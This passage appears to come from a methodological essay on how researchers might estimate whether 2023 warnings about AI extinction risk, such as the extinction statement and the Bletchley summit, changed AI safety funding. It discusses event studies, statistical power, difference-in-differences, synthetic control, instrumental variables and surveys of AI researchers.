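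The decision to create the Institute also came before the summit ended. The UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* describes partnerships already agreed with Singapore and the new American institute, and governments don't usually negotiate such agreements in a day. In the same announcement, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak committed to investing in safe AI development for the rest of the decade. That commitment is the best candidate for an effect of Bletchley on British spending.

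However, Sunak's government chose the timing of both the summit and the promise. An event study requires an event whose timing is unrelated to anything else that would have changed the outcome. A government that has come to see AI as important may well hold a summit and spend more money, and it might have spent the same amount if a diplomatic dispute had forced it to cancel the summit. The foreword to the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) called the release of ChatGPT "a Sputnik moment for humanity", which suggests that surprise at the technology prompted both decisions.

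The summit may also have changed when ministers announced money without changing how much they spent. Suppose officials planned to announce £20 million in February 2024 but moved the announcement to November 2023 so that Sunak could make it at the summit. A researcher whose window closed in December would find a gain of £20 million. Including the next quarter would reduce the total change to zero, because funding in early 2024 would be £20 million below its expected path.

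For a private foundation, Bletchley was closer to an outside shock. But the summit had been public knowledge since June, so a foundation that follows AI policy could have adjusted its plans over the summer. In November, it would have learned only from the parts of the summit it hadn't expected.

The AI companies may have acted early too. The Frontier Model Forum announced its $10 million safety fund a week before the summit. The date alone doesn't show whether the companies timed the announcement for the summit, created the fund because of it, or happened to finish their preparations that week.

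If companies act in anticipation of the summit, the estimated effect can have the wrong sign. Suppose companies normally commit $10 million a month to AI safety, and the summit prompts another $10 million, which they announce a week before it starts. October's total is $20 million and November's is $10 million. A researcher who used October as the baseline would conclude that the summit had cut funding in half, when it had increased funding.

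A common remedy is to date the event from when people first learned about it. For Bletchley, that would move the date to June, within weeks of the extinction statement, and make the effects of the two events almost impossible to separate. The researcher could instead keep the November date and take the baseline from an earlier month, but would then have to assume that nobody had started to react by that month.

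Using payment dates for the Forum's fund would avoid the problem of anticipation but create a longer delay. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists 11 recipients, who share more than $5 million under calls for proposals issued late in the previous year. The money arrived long after the summit, and choices made in those calls and in selecting recipients affected when it did.

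### How much data would be enough?

Even with perfect dates, Open Philanthropy's grants vary too much in size for a quarterly study to detect a doubling in its spending. McAleese's median grant is $257,000 and his mean is $1.67 million. Dividing his total of about $336 million by the mean gives about 200 grants, or six or seven a quarter, depending on whether the count starts in 2015 or 2017. The illustrative calculation here uses six.

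Assume that grant sizes follow a lognormal distribution, which means that their logarithms follow a bell curve. The ratio of the mean to the median then determines the spread:

σ² = 2 × ln(1.67 ÷ 0.257) = 3.74

standard deviation ÷ mean = √(e^3.74 − 1) = 6.4

Here σ is the standard deviation of the logarithms. The standard deviation of a single grant is 6.4 times the mean, or about $10.7 million. Adding grants together averages out some of the variation, so for a quarter with six grants the ratio of standard deviation to mean falls to 6.4 ÷ √6, or 2.6. The expected total for that quarter is $10 million, with a standard deviation of about $26 million. Doubling the funding would add $10 million, and ordinary variation could easily hide an increase of that size or produce one by chance.

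The test improves only slowly as the periods get longer. At six grants a quarter, the expected total for a year is $40 million, and the difference between two such years has a standard deviation of about $74 million even if nothing has changed. A test with a 5 per cent false-alarm rate would detect a true doubling only about 8 per cent of the time, according to a normal approximation that is crude for such uneven data.

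The table gives the approximate number of grants needed for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a doubling. All the figures are illustrative.

| What the researcher measures | What doubles | Grants needed | Time needed on each side of the event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total dollars | Total funding | 650 on each side | 27 years |
| Logarithm of grant size | Typical grant size | 120 on each side | 5 years |
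| Number of grants | Number of grants | 24 before, 48 after | 1 year |

The lognormal assumption probably exaggerates the problem, since a real funder's budget limits its largest grants. But even if the ratio for a single grant were 3.2 rather than 6.4, a study of total dollars would need about 160 grants on each side of the event, or almost seven years of data both before and after it.

Counting grants is far more precise because a $20 million award counts the same as a $20,000 one. The figures for this method assume that grants arrive independently, so they overstate its precision for a funder that decides in rounds. A count can also miss the effect altogether, because a funder can double its spending by making larger grants rather than more of them.

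### Why a test for earlier trends can mislead

Before trusting an event study, researchers often test whether the leads are close to zero. If none is statistically significant, they conclude that funding was following its expected path before the event. Roth (2022) showed in *Pretest with Caution* that this check can miss serious problems and can even make the final estimate worse.

Roth simulated how an unaccounted-for steady trend would bias the results of 12 event studies from leading economics journals. He first chose trends that the usual test would detect only half the time. In the worst case, the bias was larger than the reported effect, and a 95 per cent confidence interval contained the true effect only 24 per cent of the time.

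Suppose a study has one estimate before the event and one after it, equally noisy and equally far in time from the baseline. The event has no effect, but the outcome is rising steadily, so the trend pushes the earlier estimate below zero by as much as it pushes the later one above zero. If the test detects the earlier gap half the time, the researcher will also find a false effect after the event half the time, rather than the intended 5 per cent.

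The bias can be larger in datasets that pass the test. Some datasets with a rising trend pass because chance has pushed the earlier estimate up towards zero. The earlier and later estimates share a baseline, so a chance error in it moves both in the same direction. In datasets that pass, the later estimates therefore tend to be too high as well. In most of the studies Roth examined, the bias was larger among the simulations that passed.

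The test has little power on grant data. McAleese's series for the main specialist funders rose by about $13 million a year on average. Suppose a single funder's giving rose at that rate, with as much variation as in the illustration above. Comparing the year before the extinction statement with the year after it would, on average, attribute $13 million of ordinary growth to the statement. A test comparing the two years before the statement would detect the trend only slightly more than 5 per cent of the time, barely above its false-alarm rate.

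None of the 12 papers discussed how large an earlier trend its data could rule out. For AI safety funding, the researcher should report that figure and recalculate the effect assuming a trend of that size. If growth of $30 million a year is compatible with the earlier data and would explain the whole increase after the statement, readers should know that.

### What daily bond prices make possible

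Financial data avoid many of these problems. For example, *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) examines how the yields on US government bonds changed around the release of new AI models. A bond's yield is the annual return an investor earns by buying it at its current price and holding it until it is repaid. If people expect AI to make them much richer, or doubt they will survive it, they have less reason to save, so yields should rise.

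The July 2026 revision covers 30 release dates between November 2022 and December 2025, for models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The outcome is the daily change in yields, and the main window runs from 30 trading days before each release to 30 after. The equation resembles the one for grants, but each lead and lag coefficient is an average over 30 events. Adding up the coefficients gives the total change in yields since the start of the window.

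Yields fell around model releases, by an average of more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities. The decline typically began 10 to 15 trading days before a release and lasted about six weeks after it. It may have started early because some outsiders already knew about the models. For example, METR had access to OpenAI's GPT-4.5 a week before the public did.

Andrews and Farboodi tested the result against chance in two main ways. They drew 5,000 sets of random dates, with the same number in each year as the real releases, and compared changes in yields around the random and real dates. They also kept the release dates fixed and shifted the bond data forwards and backwards by up to 199 trading days, which allows for the possibility that one company's release prompts another's. The table shows the p-values, corrected for the number of bonds tested. A p-value is the probability of a result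 at least as extreme if releases had no effect and the test's assumptions held.

| Test | 15 trading days on each side | 30 trading days on each side |
|---|---|---|
| Random dates | 0.039 | 0.132 |
| Shifted bond data | 0.080 | 0.150 |

The evidence is therefore reasonably good for the shorter window and weak for the longer one. It is stronger when the releases are divided by how forecasts moved around them. On Metaculus, a public forecasting site, people predict when the first general AI system will arrive. The median forecast moved earlier around the time of 17 releases and later around the time of the other 13. The decline in yields was concentrated in the first group (corrected p = 0.007 in the random-date test with the shorter window). The other releases had no statistically significant effect.

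The result also held up in several checks for coincidence. Silicon Valley Bank's collapse four days before GPT-4's release could have moved bond yields on its own, but removing any single release date left the pattern largely unchanged. The first group's decline remained significant at long maturities when Andrews and Farboodi drew their random dates from Federal Reserve meetings, technology conferences or economic data releases.

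It is much less clear what investors concluded. In Andrews and Farboodi's simplest model, the average decline corresponds to either a fall of 0.049 percentage points in expected annual consumption growth or a fall of 0.098 percentage points in the yearly probability of an extreme outcome, meaning human extinction or an economy without scarcity. Other economists have proposed explanations in which growth expectations rise, for example because AI makes wealthy households richer and they save more of the gains in safe bonds. So a well-powered event study can show when behaviour changed without identifying the belief behind the change, and a similar study of grants would have the same limitation.

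The result also depends on how the researcher groups events. In *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), Björkegren found that yields fell around the release of closed models, which users can reach only through the company's service, but rose around releases of open models, which anyone can download. Averaging the two groups would hide part of both effects. Combining open letters, summits and resignations into one category of "warnings" could hide differences between their effects in the same way.

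Investors can sell a bond within seconds of reading the news, while a foundation may need six months to act on the same news. Bonds also get a new price every trading day, whereas a foundation's decision produces one database entry.

### A better study of grants

A foundation's internal files could solve some of the timing problems. The most important part of the design proposed here would be a list of all applications, including rejected ones, showing when each arrived, when a grantmaker first recommended it, and when the foundation approved or rejected it. These dates are much closer to the decision than the award dates in public databases.

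The researcher should analyse three outcomes separately. The number of applications shows whether more people are asking for money. The approval rate shows whether the foundation has become more willing to fund them, and the average award shows how much it is willing to give. A public warning might triple the number of applications, and spending would then probably rise even if the foundation's judgement had not changed.

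Applications that were already waiting when the extinction statement appeared would be especially useful. Applicants could not have rewritten them in response, so a higher approval rate after 30 May would have to come from a change in the foundation's decisions or from differences between applications decided quickly and slowly. The researcher could reduce the effect of those differences by comparing applications that had waited equally long, and could repeat the analysis around other dates to see whether slower decisions usually have a higher approval rate.

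This comparison would need data from a large foundation or several small ones. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in the approval rate from 30 to 40 per cent, the researcher would need about 350 applications decided before the statement and about 350 decided after it.

Randomisation inference measures uncertainty without assuming a bell curve. The researcher calculates the effect for every possible placebo date (a date on which no warning appeared) and finds where the real event ranks among them. Ten years of quarterly data, with four quarters required on each side of the event, give 33 possible dates. If the increase after the statement were the largest, its p-value would be 1 ÷ 33, or 0.03. If it ranked second, the p-value would be 0.06. Weekly application counts would provide hundreds of dates, but neighbouring weeks share most of their data, so each extra date would add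 less information than an independent one would.

The method also assumes that the warning could just as easily have appeared on any of the placebo dates. This is doubtful for open letters, which tend to follow impressive new models. The researcher could draw some of the placebo dates from the weeks after model releases that no prominent warning followed. Those weeks would provide a fairer comparison than ordinary weeks, although they would not help separate the effects of events that happened only days apart.

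With enough events, the researcher could also sort them by how forecasts responded. Some warnings attract heavy news coverage while expert forecasts of AI risk stay the same, and others coincide with a clear change in those forecasts. If applications and approval rates rose equally after both kinds, attention would be a more plausible explanation than new evidence. The test would be only suggestive, because a foundation's beliefs may differ from those of public forecasters.

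Before seeing the data, the researcher should register a plan in a public archive that specifies the events, the window, the definition of AI safety, the outcomes and the size of effect the study could detect. Otherwise the researcher could keep testing until one result was significant. Five events, three windows and four outcomes make 60 possible tests, and about three of them would be significant at the 5 per cent level by chance. Registration is less reliable for past events because the researcher may already know roughly how funding changed. It would work best for future warnings, and a foundation could prepare for them now by recording the date of every decision.

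## What would funders have done without the warnings?

Even a complete database of AI safety grants since 2015, correctly labelled and dated to the day of the decision, would describe only the world in which the warnings happened. To say that the extinction statement raised a foundation's spending from $60 million to $100 million, a researcher has to know what the foundation would have spent if nobody had published the statement. Better records would make the $100 million figure more accurate, but they couldn't show whether the $60 million is right.

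An event study usually estimates the counterfactual from the funder's own past, which works badly when grants are as erratic as these. The alternative is to find other funding that the warnings did not affect and assume that, without the warnings, AI safety funding would have changed in the same way. The comparison funding has to respond to the same budgets and the same excitement about new models, but not to the warnings. These requirements conflict because the funding most like AI safety funding is also the most likely to have been affected by the warnings.

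### Borrowing a trend from other programmes

The simplest way to use a comparison is difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in the comparison funding from the change in AI safety funding over the same period. Its key assumption, called parallel trends, is that both would have changed by the same amount without the warning, even if they started at different levels.

The figures below are invented. They are in millions of dollars and cover one foundation with three programmes. A public warning comes between the second and third years.

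| Programme | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety | 50 | 60 | 100 |
| Biosecurity | 40 | 40 | 50 |
| Global health | 60 | 80 | 110 |

AI safety funding rose by $40 million after the warning and biosecurity funding rose by $10 million, so the estimated effect is $30 million if biosecurity is the comparison. With global health as the comparison, it is only $10 million. The estimate also depends on whether growth is measured in dollars or percentages. Biosecurity funding grew by 25 per cent. If AI safety funding had grown by the same percentage without the warning, it would have reached $75 million, which makes the estimated effect $25 million.

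Neither comparison was moving in parallel with AI safety before the warning. AI safety funding grew by $10 million between the first two years, while biosecurity stayed flat and global health grew by $20 million. Synthetic control addresses this by combining several programmes into one comparison. Alberto Abadie and Javier Gardeazabal introduced the method in 2003 to estimate what terrorism had cost the Basque economy, using a weighted average of other Spanish regions. The researcher chooses weights that make the average follow the affected group as closely as possible before the event. The weights can't be negative and must add up to one.

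Here, the equally weighted average of biosecurity and global health funding is $50 million in the first year and $60 million in the second, exactly matching AI safety funding. It is $80 million in the third year, so the estimated effect is $20 million. With only two earlier years, however, a perfect match could easily be luck. To be convincing, the match would have to hold over many years of rising and falling funding.

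A spillover is an effect of the warning on the comparison group, and it biases both methods. Suppose the warning led the foundation to move $5 million from biosecurity to AI safety. Without the warning, biosecurity would have grown by $15 million rather than $10 million. If AI safety would have grown by the same amount, it would have reached $75 million, so the true effect is $25 million and the $30 million estimate is too high. If the warning instead added $5 million to biosecurity, the true effect is $35 million and the estimate is too low. The figures in the table are consistent with both cases.

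### The same funder's other grants

Biosecurity and global health grants from the same foundation have a big advantage as a comparison for AI safety grants, because they draw on the same assets and the same organisation publishes them. A fall in Meta's share price or a backlog in the database therefore affects all three. No outside funder's grants have this advantage as a comparison for Coefficient Giving's.

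Biosecurity is the closer match to AI safety because it also deals with rare catastrophes, and Coefficient judges the two in similar terms. The comparison works only if the case for biosecurity strengthened at the same rate as the case for AI safety would have without the warnings. Covid makes this doubtful, since interest in preventing pandemics rose and then declined after 2020.

The warnings also drew attention directly to biosecurity. The extinction statement named pandemics and nuclear war as risks of the same order as AI. A funder who came to believe that AI models might help someone design a pathogen would have reason to spend more on both AI safety and biosecurity. Coefficient announced in 2026 that it was urgently expanding both programmes. If the same fears about AI drove both increases, subtracting the biosecurity increase from the AI safety increase would remove part of the effect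 the researcher was trying to measure.

Global health grants are much less likely to respond to warnings about AI, but they are also less likely to move in parallel with AI safety grants. Raising the funding threshold rules out more health grants than catastrophic risk grants, so after the losses of 2022, health funding could have fallen and later recovered at a different rate from AI safety funding even without warnings about extinction.

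All three programmes share the foundation's overall budget. If that budget is fixed, each extra dollar for AI safety must come from somewhere else, and difference-in-differences counts it twice if it comes from the comparison programme. With biosecurity as the comparison, moving $10 million from it to AI safety produces an estimated effect of $20 million. A researcher with access to internal files could check whether the foundation set its programme budgets separately and before the warning.

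### Did the warnings take money from work on present harms?

Some foundations fund work on harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions, surveillance and lost jobs. Their grants could serve as a comparison for funding to reduce extinction risk, because the release of ChatGPT raised interest in AI generally. If the release alone would have increased both kinds of funding equally, the difference in their growth would show the effect of the warnings about extinction. This works only if the warnings didn't affect funding for present harms, and many people who work on those harms said in 2023 that the warnings were drawing resources away from them.

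*The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, gave the fullest version of this argument in the magazine Noema that summer. It argues that governments can pass only so many laws a year, academics have limited time, and funding has to follow priorities. Public attention is also limited, and people take cues from one another about where to direct it, so debate tends to gather around one subject. The article concludes that making extinction a global priority would divert attention and resources from AI's effects on workers, privacy, cybersecurity and biased decisions. It adds that work on these known harms doesn't get in the way of work on extinction.

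The argument rests on a plausible mechanism but includes no funding data. It also holds only if the total available for AI problems is roughly fixed. Worry about extinction could instead draw money from work on climate change or asteroid defence, or from people who would otherwise have spent it on themselves. Richards and colleagues expect some of the diversion to come from problems outside AI, including climate change and pandemics, and that part would not reduce funding for present AI harms.

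Erich Grunewald, who works in AI governance and sympathises more with the people worried about extinction, looked for evidence of diversion in late 2023. He examined new policies, Google searches, the Twitter followings of AI ethics advocates, foundation grants and the history of environmentalism. President Biden's executive order counted against diversion because it covered bias, fraud, privacy and jobs. Three of the four roundtables on risks at Bletchley dealt with subjects related to existential risk, which he accepted as weak evidence of diversion.

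His statistical work used Google search data from the start of 2022 onward. He assumed that general interest in AI affects interest in both AI extinction and a given present-harm topic, and that the other influences on each are independent. He was effectively comparing periods when people were equally interested in AI but searched for AI extinction to different degrees. The table gives some of his estimates, in standard deviations. The second column shows the effect of a one-standard-deviation rise in interest in extinction. The third compares search interest after the warnings with its level between ChatGPT's release and the warnings.

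| Search topic | Estimated effect (95% interval) | Change after the warnings |
|---|---|---|
| Copyright | −0.3 (−0.44 to −0.10) | +1.3 |
| AI ethics | −0.1 (−0.24 to −0.02) | +1.0 |
| Algorithmic bias | +0.2 (−0.03 to 0.39) | +0.5 |
| Algorithmic Justice League | +0.3 (0.06 to 0.49) | +0.3 |
| Emily M. Bender, a critic of large language models | +0.4 (0.20 to 0.59) | −0.1 |
| AI Now Institute | 0.0 (−0.13 to 0.29) | +0.9 |

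Of 14 topics, two had effects clearly below zero and two clearly above it. Grunewald found that interest in present harms had not fallen, with copyright as a possible exception, but the interval for AI ethics also excludes zero. He considered the analysis weak evidence because of likely confounders. For example, journalists may quote Bender in articles about extinction because she disputes the idea, which would raise searches for both Bender and extinction. And if headlines about extinction made people search for AI in general, holding general interest constant removes part of the headlines' effect.

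The copyright figures also show why growth can't rule out diversion. Searches for copyright rose by 1.3 standard deviations after the warnings, although the estimated effect of interest in extinction was to reduce them. Something else, such as the spread of image generators, could have increased them by more. Copyright is also a very broad search term, so the rise may have had little to do with AI.

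Grunewald's funding evidence consists of grants from the Ford and MacArthur foundations to the Algorithmic Justice League, AI for the People, and the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR).

| Funder and recipient | 2021 ($ million) | 2023 ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Ford, Algorithmic Justice League | 0.57 over 5 years | 1.33 over 3 years |
| Ford, AI for the People | 0.30 | none listed |
| Ford, DAIR | 1.00 over 3 years | 1.10 over 2 years |
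| MacArthur, Algorithmic Justice League | none listed | 0.50 over 2 years |
| MacArthur, AI for the People | 0.20 over 2 years | 0.35 over 2 years |
| MacArthur, DAIR | 1.00 over 2 years | none listed |
| Total | 3.07 | 3.28 |

Ford's support for the Algorithmic Justice League nearly quadrupled, from about $114,000 a year to $443,000. Ford awarded the larger grant in August 2023, after the extinction statement. On 1 November, the day the Bletchley summit opened, ten American philanthropies announced more than $200 million for work on present harms, but did not say over what period. These grants are evidence against the expectation that this field would run out of money in 2023.

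The same grants also fit a milder form of diversion quite well. The combined total for the three recipients was only 7 per cent higher in 2023 than in 2021, although ChatGPT had made AI one of the most discussed subjects in the world in between. Without the warnings, Ford and MacArthur might have given $5 million rather than $3.28 million, or they might have given $2 million. Three recipients on irregular grant cycles are too few to tell which. The timing is also uncertain, because Ford had probably begun considering its August grants before the extinction statement, and Grunewald could not tell whether MacArthur made its 2023 awards before or after the spring. He argued only that the worst and most immediate predictions of diversion had become implausible, and the grants support that.

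The $200 million is also hard to interpret because the ten philanthropies may have been trying to restore some balance to a debate dominated by extinction. In that case, the warnings increased funding for present harms, and a study using that funding as a comparison would underestimate the warnings' effect on AI safety funding. If the warnings instead reduced funding for present harms, the study would overestimate the effect.

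### Disease lobbies and the size of the budget

American medical research has a longer record of causes competing for money. In the 1980s and 1990s, patients began to organise by disease and lobby Congress, and critics feared that the best-organised groups would take money from everyone else. *Disease Politics and Medical Research Funding* (2012), by the sociologist Rachel Kahn Best, studies this by combining federal research spending on 53 diseases from 1989 to 2007 with death rates, tax data on disease charities and records of who testified to Congress.

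*The Disease Lobbies* (The Dish, 2013) reports that each $1,000 spent on lobbying for a disease was followed, on average, by a $25,000 increase in its research funding the next year. The data can't show whether the lobbying caused the increase, because a promising discovery could bring in both lobbyists and research money.

Lobbying also changed how officials compared diseases. In 1984 Rose Kushner, a breast cancer advocate, complained that the National Institutes of Health spent about $11,000 per AIDS patient and $400 per breast cancer patient, as the Los Angeles Times's *Medical research funding tied to advocacy, study finds* (2012) recounts. Arguments about "dollars per death" followed, and over time funding came to track mortality more closely. Stigmatised diseases such as lung and liver cancer still gained less funding than would be expected from their death tolls.

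Best's dissertation, *Illnesses as Interests*, found that advocacy for one disease tended to help the others, apparently because it brought new supporters to medical research and enlarged the NIH budget. This conflicts with the newspaper's description of that budget as close to zero-sum. Some diseases received a smaller share of the budget without necessarily receiving less money. Her later chapter *Budget Battles* (Best, 2019) adds that disease campaigns succeeded most when the NIH budget was growing.

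If AI funding works the same way, warnings about extinction would be more likely to take money from work on present harms when donors' budgets are flat than when new donors are arriving. The direction of the bias in a comparison could then change over time. Money was scarcer in 2023, with Open Philanthropy's assets still recovering and FTX gone, than in 2026. A study that found the same size of effect in both years might overestimate it in 2023 and underestimate it in 2026. The analogy is loose, since disease groups lobby a legislature that can raise its budget, while a foundation can spend only what its donors have.

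*Can Private Money Buy Public Science*, by Deepak Hegde and Bhaven Sampat, examines how patient groups affect NIH grants for rare diseases through Congress. It found that lobbying had much less influence than the ratio of 25 to 1 might suggest. According to a summary from New York University's business school, lobbying and congressional earmarks together accounted for 3 to 15 per cent of the agency's new spending on rare diseases. Lobbying was particularly effective when it coincided with scientific advances or rising deaths. Attention and evidence may therefore have more effect together than either would alone, and a researcher dividing an increase in AI funding between them would have no natural way to assign the part that needed both.

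### General AI research and other countries

Excitement about ChatGPT would have affected public funding for ordinary AI research, which was not an obvious target of the warnings. This funding is a valid comparison only if it responds to new models in the same proportion as AI safety funding. That is a strong assumption, because governments also fund AI research to help their industries compete, and a new model from a foreign company gives them a reason to spend that is unrelated to safety.

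Relabelling creates a spillover here even if the money doesn't move. If a robustness project is classed as general AI research one year and its renewal is classed as AI safety the next, difference-in-differences counts the grant twice, as a loss to general research and a gain to safety, just as it does with money taken from biosecurity. The warnings could also have changed general research budgets directly, by making some officials cautious about funding more capable systems and others afraid of falling behind.

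Comparing countries would help if a warning dominated the news in some and barely appeared in others. The researcher would measure coverage, for example by counting newspaper articles, and test whether public spending on AI safety grew more where coverage was heavier. This comparison assumes that spending in the two groups would have followed the same trend without the warning. But the countries with the heaviest coverage include the United States and Britain, whose governments had more reason to act anyway because the leading AI companies have laboratories there.

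Most other countries had no AI safety programme before 2023, so comparing Britain with them would imply that it would have spent nothing new without the warnings. But Britain promised its £100 million before the extinction statement. Exposure to the warnings also crosses borders. The statement's signatories included Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University in Beijing, and Britain's new institute began with a partnership in Singapore. Private money is even harder to assign to a country, because American foundations support researchers abroad.

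### When one funder dominates

Difference-in-differences and synthetic control both work best with many independent decision-makers. AI safety has very few, and most of the private money comes from Coefficient. If Coefficient hires a new programme director or adopts a new strategy in the same year as a warning, the change affects most of the field's money, and averaging across funders can't remove its effect.

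Splitting Coefficient's total into individual grants doesn't solve the problem, because the same people approve them. Suppose a researcher has 100 grants, and a shared influence such as strategy gives any two of them a correlation of 0.2. They then carry as much information about the average as

100 ÷ (1 + 99 × 0.2) = 4.8

independent grants. Software that treats them as 100 separate decisions will report far too much certainty.

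Synthetic control also works poorly when one funder is much larger than the rest. The weights can't be negative and must add up to one, so the weighted average can't exceed the largest funder in it. In 2024 Coefficient committed about four times as much to AI safety as the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave to all causes, so no mixture of funders of the Fund's size could match it. The researcher could compare growth rates instead, but small funders' growth rates are erratic. Small funders also watch what the largest one does, and may leave a project to it or fund the same project.

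Researchers test a synthetic-control estimate by randomisation inference, using placebo funders instead of placebo dates. With four comparison funders, there are only five estimates to rank, so even the largest has a p-value of 0.2. A p-value of 0.05 would require at least 19 comparison funders, but fewer than 19 in the field have long public records.

### How wrong can the comparison be?

No available comparison is likely to satisfy parallel trends exactly. Ashesh Rambachan and Jonathan Roth's *A More Credible Approach to Parallel Trends* (2023) replaces the assumption with a limit on how badly it fails. In one version, researchers find the largest departure from parallel trends between two neighbouring periods before the event. They then assume that each later departure is at most some multiple of it, and report the range of effects consistent with that limit.

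In the invented example, AI safety's growth before the warning was midway between biosecurity's and global health's, differing from each by $10 million. The table shows the possible effects in the third year, in millions of dollars, ignoring sampling error.

| Departure allowed after the warning | Compared with biosecurity | Compared with global health |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 10 |
| As large as before | 20 to 40 | 0 to 20 |
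| Twice as large | 10 to 50 | −10 to 30 |
| Three times as large | 0 to 60 | −20 to 40 |

With biosecurity as the comparison field, the conclusion that the warning raised funding holds until departures from parallel trends reach three times their size before the warning. With global health, it fails once departures are as large as they were before the warning. Readers can then debate how large a departure is plausible, rather than whether trends were exactly parallel.

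Another version of the method assumes that the earlier gap in growth would have continued in a straight line, or changed only slightly. A straight line gives an effect of $20 million with either comparison. Allowing the yearly gap to change by up to $5 million gives an effect of $15 million to $25 million.

It is much harder to draw a conclusion from Open Philanthropy's real figures. In the early version of McAleese's data, its yearly AI safety total rose by $71 million between 2020 and 2021. If the comparison stayed flat, we would have to allow for a gap of that size in 2023 too. McAleese's later count puts the funder's 2023 total at about $46 million. Even if all of that had been new funding, the increase would have been too small to rule out zero effect. Spreading multi-year grants over their terms would reduce the earlier swings and make an effect easier to detect.

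Large public funders are steadier than AI safety funders. *Allocation of National Institutes of Health Funding by Disease Category*, which covers 46 diseases, found that the best predictor of a disease's funding in 2019 was its funding in 2008. Past budgets are a reasonable guide to what a funder like that would have spent without warnings. AI safety funders are young and growing fast, so their past budgets are not a reasonable guide to what they would have spent.

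### Using other news to isolate attention

Another approach is to find something that changes how much attention a risk gets without changing the risk. *News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief* (Eisensee and Strömberg, 2007) uses unrelated news for this. In May 1999, a storm in India killed 278 people on the day that a student shot and wounded six classmates near Atlanta. The American networks covered the shooting but not the storm, and the storm's victims received no US government relief. About a year earlier, a storm in India had killed 250 people when there was less other news. The networks covered that storm, and two days later the US ambassador declared it a disaster, which released aid.

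Eisensee and Strömberg studied 5,212 natural disasters between 1968 and 2002. The US Office of Foreign Disaster Assistance gave relief in 19 per cent of them, and about 10 per cent appeared on the networks' evening news. Simply comparing covered and uncovered disasters would have been misleading, because severe disasters attract both news coverage and aid. They therefore measured competing news in two ways, by whether the Olympic Games were on and by how many minutes the evening broadcasts gave to their top three items.

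These measures are instrumental variables, which influence the supposed cause but affect the outcome only through it. Each extra minute for the top three items reduced a disaster's chance of coverage by 1.63 percentage points and its chance of relief by 1.19 points. If relief fell only because coverage did, the effect of coverage on relief is

1.19 ÷ 1.63 = 0.73

or 73 percentage points. The version with both measures and controls for deaths and people affected gives 68 points, with a standard error of 25. It applies only to disasters on the edge of being newsworthy, which the networks cover when little else is happening. Across all disasters, the average effect of coverage is probably no more than 16 points, since some will receive aid whatever the news does and many never will.

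Two checks support the design. Competing news had no significant relationship with how many people a disaster killed or affected. Relief was also still less likely during the Olympics when the four most politically charged summer Games, which might have distracted officials directly, were excluded. A disaster during the Olympics had to kill three times as many people as one on an ordinary day to have the same chance of relief.

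Aid officials could hardly have learned much about a storm's severity from the absence of basketball news, so this is close to a pure effect of salience. But officials may also have taken coverage as a sign that voters cared, or coverage may have prompted citizens to contact their representatives. Eisensee and Strömberg could not determine which mechanism was at work.

A similar study of AI grants would need warnings whose timing is unrelated to other news. Unplanned events such as accidents and resignations would therefore suit it better than open letters, whose organisers can wait for a quiet week. The study would also need competing news that does not affect grants directly. Sporting events would be safer than a bank failure or a war, which could crowd out a story about AI but could also reduce donors' wealth or send their money elsewhere.

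The design also requires that coverage change what funders notice. This is plausible for small donors and politicians, but less so for specialist grantmakers, who follow the subject anyway. The design also could not measure the effect of the extinction statement itself, because it works only for stories that a busy news day would have pushed out of the news.

For each disaster in Eisensee and Strömberg's data, officials decided whether to give aid, usually soon afterwards. AI warnings have no matching grant decisions, so the researcher would need an outcome that responds quickly, such as daily donations through an online platform or new applications to a fund. The researcher would also need roughly 2,600 stories on busy news days and 2,600 on quiet ones to detect a fall from 20 to 17 per cent in the chance of a response, which is about the size of the effect on disaster relief. That would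 mean including thousands of minor news items, unless the researcher could find donors who react much more strongly than aid officials did.

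## Did beliefs about AI risk change when funding did?

After the public warnings of 2023, AI researchers expected powerful AI much sooner than they had before, but they did not rate human extinction as more likely. In two large surveys, one in the summer of 2022 and one in October 2023, the median researcher put the risk at 5 per cent. Researchers' combined forecast for when machines would have an even chance of outperforming people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047. If AI safety funders' beliefs changed in the same way, the expectation of earlier powerful AI might explain any increase in their spending, but a higher estimated probability of catastrophe can't.

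Grant records show only the combined effect of everything that influences a funder, while a survey can measure beliefs separately. If funding rises while funders' estimates of the probability, severity and timing of harm all stay the same, a risk update can't explain the increase. That wouldn't prove a framing effect, since the funder could also have had a bigger budget, found better opportunities or filled a gap left by another funder.

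This reasoning works only if the survey's respondents resemble the people who allocate the money, or at least react to news the same way. The survey also has to use the same question and comparable respondents each time, take place before the funding decisions, and collect enough answers to detect a change that would matter.

### Three surveys of AI researchers

Since 2016, AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, has surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI conferences. The table draws on its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) and on *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), which compares the 2022 and 2023 rounds. AI Impacts carried out another round in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. The figures for that round come from *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian financial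 news site Portfolio.

| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | 12 June to 3 August | 11 to 24 October | December |
| Where respondents had published | Two conferences | Five conferences and a journal | The same six venues |
| Responses | 738 | 2,778 | 2,052, of which 1,580 analysed |
| Response rate | 17% | 15% | 10% |
| Extinction risk, median | 5% | 5% | 10% |
| Extinction risk, mean | 15.7% | 16.2% | 18.3% |
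| Even chance that machines beat people at every task | 2060 | 2047 | 2042 |
| Even chance that machines can do every occupation | 2164 | 2116 | 2098 |
| Want society to give AI safety research higher priority | 69% | 70% | 72% |

The extinction figures are researchers' estimates of the chance that future progress in AI will wipe out humanity or permanently disempower it on a comparable scale. The forecast for every task concerns what AI Impacts calls high-level machine intelligence, the point at which unaided machines can do each task better and more cheaply than human workers.

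ChatGPT, GPT-4, the pause letter and the extinction statement all came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, but the 2023 survey closed eight days before the Bletchley summit. The 2023 survey also covered more venues. Where Grace and colleagues checked, researchers from the two original conferences answered much like the other respondents, so the wider sample probably didn't hide a change.

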